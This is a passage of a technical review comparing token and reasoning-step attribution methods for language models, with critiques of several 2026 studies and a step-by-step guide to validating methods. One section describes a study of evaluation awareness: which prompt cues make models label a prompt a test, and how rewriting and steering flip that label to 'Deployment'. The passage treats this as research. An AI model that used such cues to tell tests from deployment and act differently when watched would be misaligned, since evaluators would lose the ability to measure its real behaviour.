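A user may want scores for every step of a trace, not only for the answer. AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removes each prompt sentence and each reasoning step in turn and measures the average log-probability per token of every later step. It then fits a linear equation for each step *t*:

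log-probability of step *t* ≈ γₜ + Σᵤ βᵤₜ*I*ᵤ

where the sum runs over the earlier prompt sentences and steps, *I*ᵤ is 1 if unit *u* is present and 0 if not, and γₜ is a constant. The coefficient βᵤₜ is the score of unit *u* for step *t*.

Fitting the equation adds little if an experimenter removes each unit once, on its own. The full text gives the sum of γₜ and all the coefficients, and the text without unit *u* gives the same sum minus βᵤₜ. The difference between them is βᵤₜ, so the coefficient equals the leave-one-out score, apart from the effect of an optional penalty that shrinks the coefficients. Fitting becomes useful when the experimenter also removes units in pairs, because no single subtraction then gives the coefficient.

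For a prompt of 10 sentences and a trace of 100 steps, this takes 110 removals, while a gradient method takes 100 backward passes. Gradients lose most of their advantage in compute here, as they do when each token of an answer needs a separate heat map.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, using five datasets of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They removed up to 20 per cent of the earlier units, highest-scoring first, and measured the drop in log-probability of each later step. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher values are better.

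| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT, with added pairs | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, given an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

Thought Anchors masks one sentence at a time and measures the change in the output distribution. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model, ranked the steps from their text. Across the five datasets, AttriCoT with single removals (leave-one-out) beat Thought Anchors in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Doubling the number of runs to include removals of pairs raised the GSM8K results by only about 1 per cent, so leave-one-out was nearly as good in this test.

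AttriCoT computes its scores from the drop in log-probability after a removal, and the test measures the same quantity, which probably explains part of AttriCoT's lead over Thought Anchors. The results support removal as a standard for judging gradient rankings of reasoning steps, but they don't show how well those rankings would do, because none of the competing methods used gradients.

AttriCoT's scores are also direct, because the rest of the trace stays as written when a step is removed, but they do show where in a trace direct attribution is likely to detect the prompt's influence. Wei and colleagues report that the prompt's influence, relative to that of earlier steps, was high at the start of a trace, fell, and usually rose again in the second half. They suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but have not tested this. If they are right, direct attribution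 could rank the sentence about the boxes highly for a step that checks the answer, even if it ranks that sentence low for the answer itself.

### Three gradient methods with similar results

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used gradients to look for the few reasoning steps that a model needs. For an earlier step *i* and a later step *j*, they defined

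influence(*i*, *j*) = ‖∂(Σₜ *p*ₜ)/∂**E**ᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the tokens of step *j*, **E**ᵢ contains the embeddings of all tokens in step *i*, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. One backward pass per step *j* gives its influence scores for all earlier steps.

They used only problems that the model solved with its reasoning and usually failed without it. They first deleted steps that gave away the answer and cut the trace at the earliest point from which the model could answer correctly. They then searched for the core steps in two stages.

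1. Starting from the last step, keep the earlier steps with the most influence on it, then those with the most influence on the steps just kept, and so on.
2. Try to delete the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential. Accept a deletion only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text is still reasonably probable under the model.

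Like chained attribution, the first stage follows indirect influence, but it uses that influence to select steps instead of multiplying scores. A smaller core counts as a better result. Nikankin and colleagues also tried gradient × input and IG on the Math-500 dataset. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, as a percentage of the steps in the shortened trace.

| Source of the ranking | Steps in the core |
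|---|---|
| IG, 5 steps | 20.5% |
| Gradient norm | 22.1% |
| Gradient × input | 22.2% |
| Random order | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the text alone | 31.4% |

The shortened traces averaged about 43 steps, so the cores had roughly nine or ten steps with the three gradient methods and about eleven with random order. The standard deviations across problems were 11 to 13 percentage points, far larger than the 1.7-point gap between the gradient methods. Nikankin and colleagues report that the three methods also gave similar results on the other four models. They kept the plain gradient norm because IG's small advantage did not justify the much greater computation it requires.

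In the earlier tests, switching between these methods could turn a good result into one close to chance. The search procedure probably explains much of the difference. The ranking only sets the order in which the program tries deletions, and the program checks each one by running the model. It also retries deletions that failed earlier. These checks and retries repeatedly correct a poor ranking, so the program can find a small core even with a random order.

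On Math-500, the gradient norm beat random order by only 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points across the five models. On HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems, random order did better for one model. Order still has some effect, because Gemini's rankings led to larger cores than random order for every model on both datasets. Gemini may have ranked steps highly that a reader needs in order to follow the argument, even if the model did not need them.

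Pooling may also have reduced the differences. Each influence score combines all the tokens in a step, and the second stage ranks steps by their average influence on later ones, so a method can misjudge individual tokens and still put whole steps in a reasonable order. Those errors would still matter to a user who needs to find one misleading number in a prompt.

Reasoning traces are also repetitive. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted or replaced a single step, the model could usually still reach the correct answer from the others. Several different sets of steps may therefore be enough to reach the answer. The comparison only measured how many steps were left. Two methods could each leave ten steps with none in common, so the similar counts don't show that the three methods agreed on which steps mattered.

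That question affects the rest of the study, which uses the selected steps as labels. Nikankin and colleagues labelled the steps that the first stage dropped as removable and the final core as important, then trained a small classifier to predict these labels from the model's internal activations. The classifier was right at least about 80 per cent of the time, while Gemini, given only the text, was right at most 60 per cent. Because the gradient norm decided which steps the first stage dropped, the classifier may partly have learned to predict gradient norms. The researchers repeated the experiment with other labels to check for this. Measuring how many core steps the gradient norm, gradient × input and IG have in common would show more directly whether the choice of method affects the labels.

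## Results when token rankings are used for a task

Developers often use token rankings for tasks such as changing a model's behaviour or choosing training data. They can then judge attribution methods by how well the rankings work for the task, even if nobody knows which tokens the model relied on.

### Choosing tokens for steering

Steering changes what a model writes by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. Nguyen and colleagues derive this vector from token scores.

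1. For each of 50 prompts, IG finds the three tokens that most favour a preferred response over an undesired one, and the three that most oppose it.
2. The program replaces each group of three tokens with the baseline and records how the last token's hidden state changes in every layer.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main direction of these changes across the 50 prompts, separately for each group. The steering vector is the difference between the two directions.

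To compare attribution methods, they kept this procedure and changed only how it chose the tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen) and faithfulness to a given context (FaithEval).

| Source of the tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% |
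| Random tokens | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
| IG | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% | 59.8% |

IG had the best average, although SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on FaithEval. Random tokens raised the average by 2.7 points, more than a quarter of IG's 9.7-point gain. IG's lead over SmoothGrad is uncertain. The gap on TruthfulQA is 2.3 points, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points because about 690 of the dataset's 817 questions are left for testing.

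The plain gradient may have been at a disadvantage. Sorting tokens into favourable and unfavourable requires signed scores, which Nguyen and colleagues get for IG by summing the entries of each token's vector. If they did the same for the gradient, the ranking was identical to the one from taking the mean, which found fewer than half of the planted cues on BERT. The comparison leaves out gradient × input, which also gives signed scores.

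Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of tokens on development data, but they seem to have compared the attribution methods on the test questions, since IG's scores in that comparison are identical to their main results on TruthfulQA and FaithEval. This probably matters little, because they preferred IG from the start for theoretical reasons. One of those reasons, that plain gradients lack implementation invariance, is mistaken.

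Other choices in the procedure mattered about as much as the choice between IG and SmoothGrad. Using the log-probability of a single response as the target, instead of the difference between the log-probabilities of two responses, lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 47.4 to 45.3 per cent. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the changes in hidden states instead of taking their main direction lowered accuracy from 59.9 to 56.2 per cent. CAA, a steering method that does not rank tokens, reached 44.6 per cent on Llama, more than the version with gradient-ranked tokens. But CAA cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69 to 51 per cent, while steering with IG left it almost unchanged.

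### Why a better result does not show faithfulness

These results are a good reason to prefer IG for this steering procedure. They are much weaker evidence that IG identified the tokens responsible for the model's preferences, because the final accuracy depends on every step of the procedure, not only the ranking.

A ranking can help for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If masking words near the end of a question changes the last hidden state most, a rule that always picked the last three words might produce a good steering vector. It could easily beat random tokens without any information about the model. IG also has an advantage because the procedure replaces tokens with a baseline, and IG measures the effect of moving from a baseline to the text.

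The procedure can also hide a ranking's faults, as Nikankin and colleagues' search for core reasoning steps did. Even a faithful ranking may not improve results. If a model answers wrongly because of one misspelt name, a faithful method would rank that name first, but the effect of masking it may be specific to that prompt and add nothing useful to a vector meant for all prompts.

A test of faithfulness has to check the ranking separately from the task. Nguyen and colleagues did this for IG by removing its top-ranked tokens. The models' preference for the better response rose when they removed tokens that IG had marked as unfavourable, and fell when they removed favourable ones. This supports the signs of IG's scores, though the test has the usual weaknesses of a removal test. Running it for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient would help show whether IG steers better because its scores are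 more faithful.

### Explaining wrong answers on benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to explain errors made by small Qwen3 models in instruction following (IFEval), agentic tool use (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The attribution target was the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a token that would have put the answer right.

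| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable token pair | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

To find the pairs, four language models each proposed the first wrong token in an answer, and people checked the proposals made by at least two models. A rival token counted only if replacing the wrong token with it made the answer correct. Its logit also had to be at least 1 lower than the wrong token's, so the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the rival's probability.

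The researchers excluded about two-thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because no rival token met the conditions. On EvalPlus, they more often failed to locate the first wrong token. The results therefore apply to errors that changing a single token could have fixed. There may be no such token when an agent misinterprets its task and follows a bad plan for several pages.

The number of cases behind the conclusions is also unclear. The percentages imply about 55 usable failures for IFEval and 37 for MATH, but an appendix reports totals of 21 and 17 clean cases.

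Tan and colleagues inspected the heat map for each usable failure. If it didn't explain the error, they traced the scores through the model's layers. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, they considered the heat map alone sufficient in most cases. On MATH, a large share of errors remained unexplained even after tracing the scores. In one of these errors, Qwen3-0.6B correctly began the value of 1.0175²⁰ with 1.4 but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. They conclude that the method is informative for some failures but not all.

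The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was told to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but it put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative. In the larger Qwen3-4B, its score was clearly negative.

The heat map can't show whether Qwen3-0.6B ignored the instruction or AttnLRP missed its influence. Deleting the instruction would help to distinguish the two. If the logit difference stayed the same, the model had probably ignored it. Without such a test, the diagnosis depends on what seems plausible to the people reading the map. When two annotators judged whether the maps explained the error, they initially agreed in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases.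 After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88 per cent because their standards had become more alike, but the heat maps were no more accurate.

Tan and colleagues tested the rankings on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
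| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The two versions of LRP were nearly equal, and Tan and colleagues say either would have suited their purpose. They chose AttnLRP partly because it had done well in earlier work. The test had no random order for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the ranking; masking almost any two words in a short prompt might change the next token. The test also omits IG and gradient × input. If the gradient scores were norms, as the paper's description suggests, they had no sign, so the program would also have masked tokens that favoured the right answer. This may explain part of the gap between LRP and the gradient.

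The test shows that AttnLRP can find tokens that support an error, but the most common diagnosis is that tokens that should have opposed the error did not. One could test that diagnosis by repeating or emphasising the neglected instruction and seeing whether the error disappears.

They also checked whether the choice of rival token affected the explanation. They repeated the analysis for 12 failures with three other rivals each, and on average about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, so the explanations for these errors did not depend heavily on the rival.

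The comparison of model sizes is harder to interpret. Larger models usually preferred the right token, and their scores across the prompt were more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But AttnLRP divides up the logit difference, so when that difference falls, the scores tend to fall too, whatever made the model better.

### Different rules for different models

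Comparing attribution methods on the model in question can prevent a bad choice, as a study of biological models shows. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that identify a cell's type rely on marker genes, which biologists already associate with that type. Two of the models are language models, based on Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, that read a cell as a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. Another, scGPT, is a transformer built for gene data.

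They altered the input genes in order of relevance, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and tracked the logit of the predicted cell type. The table combines the two logit curves into one score, where higher is better. A negative score means altering the top-ranked genes lowered the logit less than altering the bottom-ranked ones.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
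|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP with AH rules | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| IG | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The AH rules, which treat attention weights as constants as CP-LRP does, did better than the AttnLRP rules on Gemma2 and worse on the other two models. These differences are small enough that the order might change with other cells. IG was almost as good as LRP on Pythia, but it was barely better than a random order on Gemma2 and far worse on scGPT, so testing it only on Pythia could have led someone to use it on models where it does poorly.

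Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also judged the methods by a different measure from the one they used for the biological question. Picking the method that ranked marker genes highest would have made them more likely to find that the models use marker genes. LRP rankings recovered marker genes much better than a ranking by gene activity did. For closely related types of blood cell, recovery was better when the model's prediction was correct.

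In a second task, they simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes regulated which. A model learned to predict how altering one gene affects a cell, and they tested whether LRP could identify the genes that the altered gene directly regulates. They developed their analysis on one simulated cell type and fixed it before evaluating a second, where the results were similar.

Another test simulated a biologist who knows only a few of the regulatory links. The LRP rankings clearly beat random sets of target genes, a result that could have been mistaken for a discovery. But they did no better on the true network than on randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. The rankings had picked out genes that responded strongly to the alteration, whether they were direct targets or were affected through other genes. When the whole network was known, one kind of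 LRP score was modestly better at finding direct targets on the true network than on the rewired ones.

### Looking for signs of evaluation awareness

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used IG to study which parts of a prompt lead a model to classify it as a test. They did not compare IG with another attribution method. They asked Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium to label 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then attributed the difference between the logits of those two answers, using 50 IG steps from a baseline of zeros.

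In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total attribution, compared with about 45 per cent in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model reacts to a few features of the format, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options, while the larger one uses the context as a whole.

The choice of prompts could have produced part of this result. Another language model wrote them around two kinds of trigger, test-like formatting and artificial inputs such as a city called "Exampleville", so the high scores for formatting tokens are unsurprising. We can't tell from these prompts how much formatting matters compared with other cues in real evaluations.

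The difference in concentration may also come from IG's approximation. If it is less accurate in the larger model, the errors could spread that model's scores over many tokens, which would look like sensitivity to context. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the logit difference would reveal large errors. Removing the brackets from the prompts would test the main claim directly. If the claim is right, the smaller model should change its answer more often than the larger one.

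In a separate test, Singh and Chaudhary classified the reasons that models wrote for their answers. Formatting and artificial inputs made up 90 per cent of the reasons for Phi-3 Mini and 60 per cent for Phi-3 Medium, which fits the IG results. They acknowledge, however, that written reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

They also used the IG results to edit prompts. A language model rewrote 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests, drawing on phrases that IG had linked to "Deployment". The rewrites changed the answer to "Deployment" in 59.5 per cent of cases for Phi-3 Mini and 48.0 per cent for Phi-3 Medium. The average across six models was 48.2 per cent, and it rose to about 70.5 per cent when they also steered the hidden states.

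The editor's instructions went well beyond swapping phrases. They included imitating real-world settings such as a workplace message, using realistic names and removing the language of testing. A prompt rewritten this way no longer looks like a test, so "Deployment" is a sensible answer whether or not IG found the right tokens. Comparing it with an editor given the same instructions but no phrases from IG would show what the attribution added. The editing results also don't follow model size closely. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, changed its answer in 46.5 per cent of cases, slightly less often than Phi-3 Medium.

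### Selecting parts of reasoning traces for training

Long reasoning traces contain repetition and abandoned attempts, and a model trained on them may learn to imitate both. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, used IG to decide which parts to learn from. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and scored its tokens for their influence on the correct answer, with a padding token as the baseline. For a segment of *N* tokens, they then computed

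strength = Σ|IG| / √*N*

consistency = |ΣIG| / Σ|IG|

where both sums run over the segment's tokens. A segment with the scores 2, −1 and 1 has a strength of 4/√3, or 2.3, and a consistency of 2/4, or 0.5. If all the scores have the same sign, the consistency is 1.

They kept the strongest segments, accounting for up to 70 per cent of the total strength, and dropped any with a consistency above 0.8. They interpret very high consistency as shallow reasoning, such as explaining an answer that is already clear, and a mix of positive and negative attributions as reflection. The model still read the whole trace during training but learned to predict only the selected segments. Compared with training on full traces, this improved accuracy by up to 4.7 per cent and shortened outputs by up to 18 per cent.

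Even uninformative scores would favour longer segments under these rules. If every token had a score of the same size and a random sign, a segment of 100 tokens would have five times the strength of a segment of four. The short segment would fail the consistency rule one time in eight, and the long one almost never. The selected segments were longer than average, making up about 33 per cent of segments but 45 per cent of tokens. IG's selections should therefore be compared with random segments of the same lengths. The improvement over training on full traces shows that selection helped, but not that IG's scores were the reason.

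Wang and colleagues rejected leave-one-out because removing an early segment changes little when later text still contains that segment's results. IG on a finished trace has much the same problem, as the boxes-of-pens example showed, although they expected it to capture this indirect influence.

They did check the selected segments without using IG. They gave the model each trace up to successive segments, sampled 32 answers after each one, and measured how much the share of correct answers rose. The selected segments raised it more than the others did. This is evidence that the selection was informative, because they had not tuned the initial cutoffs used in the comparison. They then used the same measure to choose the 70 per cent cutoff, so the gap at that cutoff doesn't independently confirm the result. The traces for this step came from a different set of problems than the final benchmarks.

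The rejected segments also repeated earlier text more often, and a language model classified 49 per cent of them as unfinished, compared with 26 per cent of the selected ones. A filter that removed repeated and unfinished segments without using attribution might therefore achieve much of the same gain.

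## How to choose a method for a new setting

Published comparisons can narrow the candidate methods, but they can't settle the choice for a new model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, the better method differed between two versions of Gemma-2b tested on the same IMDb film reviews. The L1 gradient norm needed less masking than gradient × input for the fine-tuned version (29.1 against 36.1 per cent), but slightly more for the instruction-tuned one (42.1 against 41.2 per cent). A developer therefore has to compare methods on the model and kind of text they will be used for.

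The nine steps below use an invented example. A retailer's open-weight model reads refund requests of about 150 tokens and answers "approve" or "refuse" under a 30-day policy. Some refusals look wrong, and a developer wants to know which words in the requests led to them.

### 1. Write down the decision and the question

The decision determines what the scores should measure.

| Decision | Question | Direct check |
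|---|---|---|
| Which word to reword so that the answer changes | Sensitivity: where does a change have the most effect? | Try other words in that place |
| Which details to hide from the model | Removal: what happens without this detail? | Run the model without it |
| Whether to trust the model with customers of both sexes | Replacement: what happens with a different name or pronoun? | Run the model with the other word |

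Suppose the retailer wants to hide irrelevant details from the model, which is a question about the effect of removing tokens. Gradient norm is a less natural choice for this than gradient × input or integrated gradients (IG), though it may still find the right tokens. If the developer already suspects one detail, such as the customer's name, they can test it directly by swapping the name in a few hundred requests, without ranking the tokens.

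### 2. Fix the target score and the units

For a two-way decision, the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve" is a suitable target. The log-probability of a whole response is riskier, because effects on different words can cancel out. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) used sampled Shapley values to score how five parts of a prompt affected a model's list of hobbies for Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Of the five parts, it had the largest effect on golf, but its total over the three hobbies was −0.07, the closest to zero.

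The developer also has to decide what counts as one unit. Miglani and colleagues treat "Palm Coast" as one unit because changing "Palm" alone produces a city that doesn't exist. They also suggest grouping related details, such as a city and its state. Likewise, "95 days" should be one unit in the refund requests. The rule for merging token scores into units can change the ranking, so the developer should choose that rule before comparing methods.

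### 3. List the candidates and the comparison methods

A reasonable list for the refund model is gradient × input, the L2 gradient norm, IG with two different baselines, and AttnLRP if the software supports the model. The list should be short, because each extra configuration is another chance for a poor one to look good by luck.

The test also needs three comparison methods: random scores, token position and leave-one-out. Random scores show how often a ranking finds the cue by chance. Ranking tokens by position, such as last first, shows whether the cue can be found from its usual place alone. If most customers put the purchase date at the end, a method that favours late tokens will often find the date even if its scores reflect nothing about the model. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a token, so when that effect is the question, a gradient method is only worth using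 if it comes close to leave-one-out with less compute.

Methods that alter the text need a realistic number of altered copies. When Bastings and colleagues gave LIME 100 altered copies of each IMDb review, it found 44 per cent of the tokens in ordered pairs on BERT. It found 70 per cent with 1,000 copies and 71 per cent with 3,000. Someone comparing methods with only 100 copies would have rejected LIME because of a poor setting.

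### 4. Build prompts with planted cues

The validation prompts should resemble the real ones in length, wording and layout. Length matters because most methods in Bastings and colleagues' tests did worse on longer texts. The developer can take real requests that the model approved and change the purchase date to "95 days ago". If the model then refuses an edited request, the date is the planted cue.

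If you make the test texts from approved requests, the rest of each text is evidence against the new answer. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the cue contradicted the original label, and got nearly the same results.

The developer can verify the cue with two swaps. Changing "95" back to "12" should reverse the answer, or at least move the logit difference by a set amount. A threshold of 2, for example, means the odds of a refusal change by a factor of about 7. Changing "95" to "97" should have almost no effect, which rules out that the model reacts to any edit. The developer should discard prompts that fail either test and record how many failed. If most failed, the remaining prompts may be unusually easy cases.

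Some prompts should contain the same words in places where they don't affect the answer. For example, the number in "95 Mill Road" is part of an address, so changing it should not change the answer. A method that also ranks "95" first in these prompts may be responding to the number itself rather than to its role in the decision.

A purchase date is an easy cue, since the policy requires the model to use it. Unwanted cues tend to be weaker, so the set should include details that shift the logit difference without reversing the answer. The developer could also train a copy of the model to follow an unwanted rule, as in the original planted-cue protocol. The cue can be an ordinary word, but Bastings and colleagues note that the training data must then contain no counterexamples. Results from the copy might not hold for the deployed model.

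### 5. Score the part of the ranking that people will read

If reviewers will read five tokens per request, a method should count as successful on a prompt only if the cue is among its top five tokens. A correlation over all 150 tokens would mostly measure the order of tokens they won't read.

The chance level is easy to calculate. For a cue of two tokens in a request of 150, five random picks include at least one cue token with probability

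1 − (145 × 144) / (150 × 149) = 0.066

or about 7 per cent. With 20 picks, the figure is 25 per cent, so a hit rate means little without the number of tokens read.

Other uses need different measures. For example, if a program will hide every token above a certain score, the developer should count the harmless tokens it hides as well as the cues.

### 6. Add a test of another kind

A planted cue is artificial, so the second test should use real requests with no cue added. The developer can replace the five highest-ranked tokens in each refused request with plausible text from other requests, measure the change in the logit difference, and compare it with the change from replacing five random tokens. If possible, the random tokens should include about as many names, numbers and ordinary words as the top five, since replacing a number may affect the model more than replacing "the".

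The comparison with random tokens can reverse the conclusion about an explanation. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tests on reasoning steps, removing the steps that an explanation ranked highest gave Llama-70B an apparently excellent comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task, but 80 per cent of random sets of the same size scored at least as high.

If the two tests favour different methods, the test closer to the decision should count for more. The retailer wants to hide details, so the effect of replacing tokens in real requests matters more than finding purchase dates. A method that fails the replacement test may still be suitable for finding planted instructions or other strong cues, but the developer has no evidence that it suits the original purpose.

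### 7. Choose on one set of prompts and report on another

The best score among many configurations overstates how good that configuration is. Suppose 16 configurations would each find the cue in 70 per cent of prompts in the long run. On 100 prompts, each score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 16 would be about 78 per cent on average. In practice, the configurations find many of the same cues, so the overestimate is smaller, but it can still be several points.

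The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of prompts and report its hit rate on another. All versions of a request have to go into the same set. Otherwise the second set contains near-copies of prompts that the developer used to make the choice.

Suppose two methods, A and B, remain after the first set, and the developer tests both on 100 new prompts. A finds the cue in 78 and B in 70.

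| | B finds the cue | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the cue | 63 | 15 |
| A misses it | 7 | 15 |

The 78 prompts on which the methods have the same result can't show which is better. They differ on 22, and A wins 15 of these. If the two were equally good, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss. An exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

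*p* = 2 · Σₖ C(22, *k*) / 2²², for *k* = 15, …, 22

where C(22, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 22. The result is about 0.13, so a gap of this size is not unusual for equally good methods.

A and B may still differ. A rough 95 per cent interval for A's advantage runs from −1 to 17 percentage points, and 17 points could matter a great deal. With 400 prompts and the same proportions, A would win 60 to 28, *p* would be about 0.001, and the interval would narrow to between 3 and 13 points. If the true difference is 8 points and the methods disagree this often, about 260 prompts give an 80 per cent chance of a *p*-value below 0.05. The extra prompts have to come from different requests, because four paraphrases of each original would not provide four times as much evidence.

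A may not be the right choice even if it clearly outperforms B. Suppose A is IG with 50 steps and B is gradient × input. If the developer wants to find unwanted cues that recur across 10,000 requests, a cue that affects 200 of them would appear in the top five about 156 times with A and 140 times with B. The developer would notice it with either method, so B is better because it needs a fiftieth of the computation. But if every customer is to receive an explanation, A would find the relevant cue for about 800 more of the 10,000 requests, which may justify the extra computation.

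### 8. Reject rankings that do not clearly beat random scores

The developer should set the required hit rate before seeing the results. A method that finds 15 per cent of cues when chance is 7 per cent may pass a statistical test if the sample is large enough, but reviewers using it would miss most of the cues. The method should also outperform ranking tokens by position, which requires no computation.

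Testing many configurations against random scores also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If 16 useless configurations each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 56 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty correct their *p*-values for the number of tests. Testing only the chosen configuration on the second set of prompts avoids the problem.

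Sometimes no candidate method consistently beats random scores, as with the instruction-tuned Gemma on AG-News. In that case, a developer should not use the rankings, even if the heat maps look sensible. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between how well token scores matched human highlights and how well they performed against random sets.

The developer can still test specific suspicions by editing the text. The failure may also have a fixable cause, such as a target score that mixes several words or a cue that appears twice in the prompt.

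### 9. Confirm individual findings by editing the text

A good hit rate doesn't guarantee that any particular highlight is right. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a software tutorial, applies IG to Llama 2 with the same prompt about Dave. The highest-scoring token is "lives", ahead of his job and his city, but the tutorial doesn't test this result. A simple test would be to change "lives" to "resides" and measure the change in the log-probability of the listed hobbies. If the change is very small, the choice of verb was not important, though IG might have assigned "lives" some of the credit for the phrase around it.

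In the refund case, suppose "birthday" often appears among the top five tokens in refused requests. The developer can replace "birthday present" with "present" and compare the effect with that of a similar edit elsewhere in the request. If the developer tests 20 suspicious words this way, one or two may seem to matter by chance. Repeating the tests on a second batch of requests would show which effects are real.

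### Defaults in Captum and Inseq

Two software libraries, Captum and Inseq, cover most of these methods. Captum is Meta AI's open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, and Inseq builds on it for models that generate text. Their default settings give different scores for the same method, so the method's name alone doesn't specify how the scores were computed.

| Setting | Captum's gradient tool for language models | Inseq |
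|---|---|---|
| Target score | Log-probability | Next-token probability |
| Reducing a token's vector to one number | Sum, which keeps the sign | L2 norm, which loses it |
| Rescaling | None | Scores for each output token add up to 1 |
| Completeness gap for IG | Not available through this tool | Available on request |

The three-token example shows the effect of the second row. With a baseline of zeros, IG produces the vectors (3, 0) for A, (2, −2) for B and (1.5, 0) for C.

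| Reduction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| L2 norm, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Blanking B has no effect, yet B scores almost as high as A in the second row. Inseq keeps the full vectors and lets the user choose another reduction, including the sum. Its gradient methods appear to share the same default reduction, so anyone who wants signed scores from IG or gradient × input needs to change that default.

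Captum's gradient tool accepts IG, gradient SHAP and gradient × activation, which is gradient × input when applied to the embeddings. The tutorial lists only IG, so it is worth checking the code of the installed version. A separate tool handles leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP. Captum's *API Reference* also lists plain gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, but using these with a language model requires the developer to write more code.

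Several other defaults in Captum can change what the scores explain:

- **The baseline for IG.** Captum uses 0 if the user doesn't supply a baseline. For text, the program passes this through the embedding layer as a token number, so the baseline is the embedding of token 0 and not a vector of zeros. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is an exclamation mark.
- **The response.** If the user doesn't supply one, Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* shows that the program generates up to 25 tokens, always taking the most likely one. This may differ from the answer that a customer received. The developer should supply the actual response.
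- **The start token.** Some tokenizers add a start-of-text token to every string, including the response. Unless the user tells Captum to skip it, the program also explains why the model would produce that token.

The gradient tool has no option for a contrastive target. For gradient × input or IG with a fixed baseline, subtracting the scores for "approve" from those for "refuse" gives the same scores as a contrastive target would, because the difference between the two words' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

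Inseq does offer a contrastive target, the difference between two probabilities. Its gradient is

∇(*p*₁ − *p*₂) = *p*₁∇log *p*₁ − *p*₂∇log *p*₂

so the less likely answer has less weight. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 and "approve" 0.01, the second term has a ninetieth of the weight of the first, and the scores are almost the same as those for "refuse" alone. A logit difference weights both answers equally. Inseq's documentation also warns that a contrast is hard to define when the two words split into different numbers of tokens, as "helpful" and "helpless" can.

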